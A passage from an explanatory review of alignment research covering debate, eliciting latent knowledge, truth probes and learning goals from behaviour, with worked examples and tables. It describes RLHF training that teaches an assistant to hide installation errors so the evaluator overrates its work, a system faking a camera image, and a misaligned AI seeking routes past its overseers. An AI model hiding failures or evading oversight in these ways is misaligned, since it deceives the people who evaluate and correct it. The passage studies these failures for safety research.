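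Some of the competing explanations are plausible. In another of their examples, a poker player with a very strong hand calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that she will. Her goals in the two cases are opposites. Someone who could read her reasoning might be able to tell which explanation is right, but only if they knew what the symbols in it meant.

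### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists also face many explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. By that measure, a person who wants coffee and perfectly pursues the opposite is hardly a more complicated explanation than the true one, although it sounds needlessly complicated. Given a program for the true pair, a few extra characters can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back.

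The third explanation is also short. A program for the true pair already determines the person's behaviour, and a few more characters turn that behaviour into a fixed habit with no goal. So both false explanations are at most slightly longer than the true one.

This proves less than the paper's title suggests. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit of length. If reversing the signs adds ten bits, the true pair still gets about 1,000 times the weight of its opposite. To show that the rule would favour a wrong pair, Armstrong and Mindermann would also have to prove that any pair people would accept as reasonable is much longer than the shortest pair, but they only conjecture this.

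They offer three arguments for it. Describing human biases precisely takes a lot of information. People disagree about what is rational, and change their own minds about it. And nobody has found a simple method of separating goals from biases, despite a long search. But these arguments mostly show that the reasonable pair is complicated, and it could still be the shortest way to generate behaviour that is itself complicated. Similar reasoning would count against the laws of physics, since someone could replace them with one law that lists everything that ever happens.

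Even so, ten bits gives little protection, because changing the programming language can change program lengths by more than that. The shortest program for a person's behaviour also might have no separate part that people would recognise as a goal.

### Putting assumptions back

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone can't supply. People often agree about each other's goals, so they must share some such assumptions.

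Shah and colleagues tested how much assumptions help. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around a grid to reach rewards. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and half acted with random noise. They trained a neural network to model how these people planned, and an AI then acted on the inferred goals.

| What the method assumes | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| People always choose the best action | 67.0% |
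| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| People have unknown biases but are close to optimal | 86.4% |
| People have unknown biases, and their goals are known for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| People have unknown biases, the same in every task | 2.6% |

The last row is roughly what one would expect from the theorem. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact planner. With perfectly rational people, it got about 87% of the possible reward, compared with 98% for the exact planner.

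Adding even a slightly wrong assumption is risky. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions that determine which errors each common theory of behaviour can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the theory can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

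### When the evaluator sees only the log

The behaviour that chatbot developers mostly learn from is people's choices between two answers, or between two records of what an AI did. The developers fit a reward function to these choices and train the AI to maximise it, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people see only part of what the AI did.

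In their model, the evaluator sees something like a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and mostly prefers whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. Each way of acting has an average true value, J, and an average value as it looks to the evaluator, J_obs. If the log depends only on what happened, standard training with unlimited data favours the behaviour with the highest J_obs. The two values are related by

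*J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻*

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the result and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the behaviour that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that E⁺ and J_obs are both higher. The AI looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification** means that E⁻ and J are both lower. The evaluator underestimates the AI less, but the AI achieves less.

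They prove that if training produces behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour but is actually worse, at least one of these failures must occur. This follows from the equation, because if J_obs is higher and J is lower than for the best behaviour, E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, so E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both.

In the main example, an assistant installs drivers, worth 1 point, and can then try to install a program. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. If the assistant suppresses error messages, a failure subtracts 6 instead, because the user dislikes hidden failures. The installation works half the time. When the log mentions only the drivers, the user thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there (a total of 1 point) or hid a failure (a total of −5), so the user values the result at −2.

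| What the assistant does | True results | How they look | J | J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, and logs any error | 11 or −4 | 11 or −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 11 or −5 | 11 or −2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. Training would avoid this only if the user were more than five-sixths sure that a short log conceals a failure.

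But suspicion can cause the other failure. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. A user who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure values that choice at −4.4. Trying the installation and logging any error looks better to the user, at −2.5, which is also its true value. The assistant therefore gives up 3.5 points to avoid appearing to hide a failure.

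The hidden error is a milder version of the faked camera image in ELK's vault example, but here the incentive to hide it follows arithmetically from the assumptions, and the assistant needs no concepts that people lack. The result depends on those assumptions, because an evaluator who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly would not overrate it on average. "Deceptive" refers only to the evaluator's errors, and the theorem doesn't require the AI to intend them.

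### Modelling what people believe

If developers knew what the evaluator believed about the AI's behaviour, they could interpret the feedback accordingly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) mentions an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that they thought the hand had grasped the ball could conclude that they valued grasping, and reward that instead of the hand's position.

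This doesn't always work. In the installation example, success looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the user thinks the two cases equally likely, feedback reveals only their average value, 11. Values of 5 for success without suppression and 17 for success with it would fit the feedback just as well. An AI that adopted these values would expect 6 points from hiding errors and 0.5 from logging them, so it would still hide them. Lang and colleagues characterise this ambiguity exactly and show that it disappears in some other cases. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, taking the evaluator's beliefs into account led to the best behaviour three times, although they attribute one of these successes to luck.

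They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result, but it covers only errors in the belief model and still assumes that people are noisily rational.

Nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features that people care about, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. They show that an approximate model can suffice if it can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations, but have not tested this.

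Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that hand-written models of belief don't carry over to open-ended tasks. They give the full record to a second AI, which is rewarded for exposing deception, and a fixed verifier checks its accusations. They prove that an AI doesn't benefit from deception if the verifier is perfect and the penalties are large enough, and that this result still holds if the verifier makes limited errors. In tests on models with up to eight billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26% more than the best alternative. The 2024 theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that nobody checks the whole record. But the verifier still has to understand what it reads, which is the harder part of ELK.

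*RLHS* (2025) deals with a related problem, in which people rate an AI before they know how its advice will turn out. It uses simulated hindsight to correct their ratings.

### Settling for part of the answer

Some recent work aims to recover less than the true reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying several genres of film before settling on thrillers. If an observer knows only that the person's choices become nearly optimal on average, the observer can learn which choice is best by guessing that it is the most recent one. But no method can reliably learn how much the person values the alternatives. If the person's choices also approach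 noisy rationality, the observer can estimate those values by counting how often the person makes each choice.

The same difficulty arises when people try to infer an AI system's goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis to an AI's beliefs about the world. Several sets of beliefs may fit its past behaviour, so the paper examines which actions the AI might take in a new situation instead of predicting a single one.

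Practical work continued because the theorems rule out only inference without assumptions, and practitioners had always made some. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if a person is noisily rational and the environment is known, behaviour determines the reward except for a quantity that depends only on the person's situation. This quantity is subtracted when the person enters a situation and added back when they leave, so it doesn't change which actions are best there.

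Economists make similar inferences. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their choices. The study predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would leave most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. They also report that Google used 110 million trips to infer which routes travellers prefer and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16% to 24%.

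The assumption that drivers usually choose sensible routes is probably close to the truth. If it is wrong somewhere, drivers can ignore the recommended route, and Google can see that they did. An evaluator who approves a log with a missing error message gives no sign that anything is wrong.

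## What the cases have in common and where they differ

An argument defeated one claim about each of the four methods, but the claims, the arguments and the role of experiments all differed.

| | Debate | Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) | Truth probes | Learning goals from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim attacked | Real debaters will do almost as well as perfect ones | A reporter that answers easy questions correctly will answer hard ones honestly | A low consistency loss shows that a probe has found truth | Behaviour, plus a preference for simple explanations, reveals goals |
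| Form of the argument | A recipe for false arguments, with examples from logic, cryptography and physics | A described situation for each training method | A theorem | A theorem, plus a conjecture about simplicity |
| Main premises | Neither debater can find the flaw, and many true claims have only long, fragile arguments | The method must work in any possible world and cost little extra | Any probe is possible, and only the loss counts | The observer assumes nothing about the person's goals or rationality |
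| Part that experiments played | Debates between people made the problem persuasive | None at first, and later tests used only concepts that people have | They showed that training can find features other than truth | They measured how much assumptions help |
| Repairs | Rules that work when an argument survives small errors | Penalties on bad reporters, then a search for explanations of a model's behaviour | Combining many probes or adding some labels, which helps only sometimes | Assumptions about people's biases or beliefs |
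| Standing in December 2026 | Repaired for some questions, but nobody knows how many | Unsolved, and nobody has proved it impossible | The argument for the method has failed, and researchers use it mostly for comparison | The theorem stands, and practical work relies on assumptions |

### The same evidence either way

In all four cases, the critic describes a good outcome and a bad one that look the same to whoever supervises the system. The honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answers to every training question. A probe that tracks truth can have the same loss as one that tracks coin tosses. Someone who always picks tea may like tea or may be pursuing the opposite of what they like. In a debate, the judge sees a long argument that one side trusts and the other doesn't, whether or not the argument is honest.

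To make an argument like this, a critic only has to describe the second possibility and check that it looks as good as the first. The critic doesn't need to know what neural networks usually learn, so the conclusion also applies to models that nobody has built yet. More data of the same kind won't distinguish the two possibilities, because both will fit the new data too.

These arguments also showed what was missing. Theorists working on obfuscation found an exact condition, stability, under which an honest debater wins. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem showed that an observer must assume something about what people want or how rational they are. A failed experiment is often less informative. When Guan and Hou's small models didn't learn prover-estimator debate, the cause could have been the rules, the size of the models or the changes to the protocol.

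The two theorems are the most certain results, but they seem to have changed practice the least. They cover every way of sorting questions and every way of planning, including countless ways nobody expects to encounter. Practitioners could give up the refuted claim and carry on. The case against debate consisted of a recipe and a few worked examples, yet it led theorists to spend years on repairs. Researchers may have responded less to an argument's certainty than to how easily they could imagine a real model failing that way.

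### What the arguments left open

Training could still favour one of two outcomes that look equally good, as it did in the quirky models, where probes on the middle layers mostly reported the truth. Arguments don't establish how often a problem occurs either. Six years after Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, nobody has measured how often a trained debater could use one. ELK's later counterexamples assume that a model has concepts that people lack, and only research on real models can show how common that is.

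A worst-case verdict also doesn't measure how useful an imperfect method is. In 2022, ARC gave a correct counterexample to ideas like the one behind Anthropic's tool for turning a model's internal activity into text, but the tool was useful anyway.

### Why assume the worst?

The main reason Christiano and colleagues give for judging methods by counterexample is lack of time. They fear a method that works for human-level AI may break down soon afterwards, before anyone can develop a new one. For example, a method might rely on AI systems being unable to outsmart people, which could quickly stop being true. Clear warnings might appear only when the danger is close. Today's models may be too weak to show the failure in an experiment, but people can still reason about it.

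Their other reasons are more practical. They can test many training methods on paper in the time it would take to implement one. A method that has to work in every possible world must also work in very simple ones, so they can start with cases they can analyse by hand. They also expect the high standard to narrow the search by ruling out most ideas early. Christiano adds in *My research methodology* that he hasn't seen any alignment method that works because a model is complicated, so he doubts that a method which fails on simple reasoning will succeed on complex reasoning.

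Christiano and colleagues partly agree with people who distrust theoretical work on alignment. They think it is very hard to make reliable progress without something like proof or experiment, and that many questions in alignment theory will turn out to be badly posed. They believe their game provides enough feedback because either side can demand more detail. They also expected the work to be useful even if they never found a solution, since experimenters can use a description of how a method could fail to decide what to measure. This has happened at least once, when "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" looked for students that copy their supervisors because the ELK report had described the human simulator.

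A commenter under *My research methodology* compared the approach to a technique from programming research. The goal is to show that some method is safe in every plausible world, which is hard to do in one step. The technique divides it into two easier searches:

1. Choose a method and start an empty list of worlds.
2. Look for a world in which the method fails. If there is none, stop.
3. Add that world to the list, and look for a method that works in every world on the list.
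4. Go back to step 2.

When the task is to write a program, software can sometimes prove at step 2 that no failing case remains. Alignment methods are weaker here because the search stops when people can't think of another failing case, even though one may still exist.

Another reader similarly objected that thinking of one failure may be quick, but a successful method has to survive every plausible failure, and a method that works on simple cases may not work on real ones. Christiano replied that researchers were still a long way from any method that survives the simple cases, so they could work quickly for a while. He suspected that a method that did survive them would have roughly the right structure, but said that how close it would be to working in practice was an open question.

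### When is a story good enough?

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah liked the approach but asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is convincing enough to look for a new method. Years earlier, people had objected that iterated amplification would struggle to translate between languages if the human helpers knew only one of them. Shah wanted to know why Christiano only later treated this objection as a reason to change course.

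Christiano answered that he considers a story plausible until someone shows that it isn't, so his standard is low. He had known of possible failures all along but had hoped that modest changes would fix them. He also mentioned the problems in Barnes's report on debate, which he said "should have been obvious in advance". There had been too many possible problems to give each the attention it deserved.

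That remark helps explain what the debates between people contributed. Researchers already knew that obfuscated arguments were one of many possible problems, and they learned that this one was serious by watching intelligent players get stuck on puzzles about icebergs.

While discussing a summary he had drafted for his Alignment Newsletter, Shah extended his question with a story that seems to defeat any method. The developers fail to think of some circumstance, and the model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they did think of but fails disastrously when the unforeseen one occurs. Nobody can rule this out, so if it counts as a counterexample, no method can ever pass.

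Christiano replied that he starts from a story like this, then asks what the model learned and why that would make it kill people in this circumstance. Sometimes the added details contradict each other and he drops the story. But he can't specify every detail of a large model, so eventually he has to decide that the story is plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah said he didn't think they disagreed, but he didn't feel able to use the approach himself.

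Wei Dai, who has a background in cryptography, asked why the comparison with that field didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made Dai. Christiano thought that theorists can usually describe attacks that a security proof doesn't cover, and that such gaps remain mostly because people don't care enough about security to close them. He conceded that he might become more pessimistic if he went through real cases where the analysis had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. But he thought the two fields might differ, because alignment is more about not creating an adversary in the first place.

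### Is anything searching for the failure?

How to interpret a counterexample depends heavily on whether there is an adversary. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people assume the worst for several different reasons and often confuse them. Each reason calls for a different answer to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Answer to "that's far-fetched" |
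|---|---|
| Something is searching for your weak point | It will find rare cases too |
| Most of the available options are bad | Let's discuss how common the bad ones are |
| You want a general solution | A solution to the hard case also covers easier ones |
| Your work matters most if things are worse than you expect | I agree, but that's where I can help most |
| Many unlikely things could each go wrong | I agree, but it's still worth preventing them |

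Shlegeris had recently caught himself confusing the first two. A misaligned AI may look for a way past its overseers, so blocking most routes achieves little. Training is different because gradient descent isn't trying to produce a harmful model. If half the models it might find are safe, the developers have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The risk then depends on how common the bad models are, "not whether they exist at all".

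The ELK vault involves both situations. The system searches for actions whose forecasts people will rate highly, so it will tend to find a plan that fakes the camera image even if such plans are rare. But nothing searches for a human simulator, at least while the labels contain no mistakes for the simulator to copy.

In debate, training a model to win pushes it to find arguments that its opponent can't refute, so such arguments are a problem even if they are rare. A truth probe has no opponent, and its failures depend on which features happen to be prominent. People whose goals an AI is trying to learn aren't adversaries either, but an AI that maximises a slightly wrong reward function will tend to find the situations where the function is wrong. That is why the driver-installing assistant learned to hide its errors.

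Christiano and colleagues use worst-case reasoning mostly for the third reason, the search for a general solution. A commenter on *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much easier to think about than a realistic one. The only simpler assumption is that the problem never comes up. This is a good defence of worst-case reasoning as a research method, but it also means that a successful counterexample isn't a forecast. Readers who treat it as one make the mistake Shlegeris describes.

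One reader of *My research methodology* thought alignment researchers were too reluctant to rule out failures by making assumptions about the world, such as that a capable group of people will oversee the AI. Christiano's procedure does allow such assumptions, and he sometimes adds one and discards the failure stories that violate it. The repairs to debate and to learning goals from behaviour work in much the same way. The value of these repairs depends on whether their assumptions hold, which usually has to be tested by experiment.

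### How verdicts on paper go wrong

A counterexample can be too vague. Christiano and colleagues accept that if nobody could fill in the details of one, they would have relied too much on intuition. This had already happened with the AI that simulates every atom. Christiano acknowledges in *My research methodology* that he is in a weaker position than a computer scientist, who can fully specify a network on which an algorithm runs slowly, because nobody can fully specify a story about the world.

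In the comments under ARC's announcement of the ELK report, Ramana Kumar doubted one of its central ideas, that it could be unambiguous whether a diamond is in the room even if people couldn't tell from any observations. The reply was that both can be true in toy worlds where the connection between diamonds and human beliefs is fully known, but that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity" and the existing counterexamples might have unrecognised problems.

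A counterexample may also assume more than it appears to. Barnes came to think it plausible that her own recipe for obfuscated arguments fails under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. Some counterexamples to ELK penalties require a world with several unusual features at once. Such mistakes are hard to notice because a convincing counterexample discourages people from trying the method, so they may never run the experiment that would expose the mistake.

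The people who judge a counterexample may share a blind spot. One person can play both builder and breaker, and ARC judged the entries to its own contest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a historical example of a shared blind spot. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves needed a medium, the aether, although they had little evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

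### How far experts agree

Experts often disagree about research that exists only on paper. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals for experiments, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about the same as chance.

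Afterwards, researchers who reported strong confidence agreed 68% of the time with colleagues who hadn't been part of their discussion. Across all confidence levels, agreement was still only 49%. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with a wide gap between the scores, which left 92 pairs. They estimate agreement on these pairs at 77%.

This is only indirect evidence about counterexamples, because the researchers were comparing the overall quality of proposals, not deciding whether an argument worked. A reader of *TASTE* also calculated that they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

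In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. The largest share, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Counterexamples leave the same kind of question open, so people can accept every step of the human simulator argument and still disagree about whether to try the method. *rTaste* (2026), a test of AI agents' research judgement, also points out that people who evaluate an idea in advance can change their opinion after the work is done.

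*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison. They collected 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other fields where the correct answers aren't known. Their working assumption is that people can agree more easily on the quality of an argument than on its conclusion, especially when they see the argument next to the position it attacks.

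In one example, someone claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what she believes, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critique objects to the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to. It scored 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 wrongly rated the first critique as strong, giving it 0.9 for strength.

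A counterexample to an alignment method is also an objection to a stated claim, so experts may agree about it more often than they did about the proposals in *TASTE*. But a few published examples can't establish how often experts agree. The totals imply that at least 444 of the 951 critiques had only one rater, nearly always Cooper. Cooper and colleagues discussed their largest disagreements with each other, and they acknowledge that the ratings are partly subjective. Agreement within such a small group could come from shared intuitions.

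### Tests that leave out the hard case

Experiments have the opposite weakness. A method can pass because the test never included the case that would defeat it. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving and Pfau, argue that this is hard to avoid in alignment. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with planted flaws. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real system, and that judgment is an argument on paper, with the usual weaknesses of such arguments.

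Repeating an experiment in different ways helps less than it seems if all the versions share an assumption. Suppose ten studies support a method and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if all ten are misleading whenever one shared assumption is false, and only then, the chance is 10%.

The experiments on ELK and debate provide little evidence about cases unlike the ones they tested. Even if every method succeeded on all the ELK test beds, we wouldn't know how the methods handle concepts that people lack. A hundred more debates about stories would tell us little about arguments with no decisive passage to quote.

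In most sciences, researchers find mistakes like these through later experience. Bowkis and colleagues warn that in alignment they might find them only after a company has released a dangerous system. They expect the problem to get worse as AI agents do more of the research, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. An agent might also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

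Contrast-consistent search shows that a promising result can hide the hard case. In most of its ten original datasets, truth was probably one of the most prominent differences between the "Yes" and "No" texts, so the probes could have scored well by detecting either truth or whatever stood out. They did badly on COPA, where something else stood out, but this was hard to see in the average over all ten datasets.
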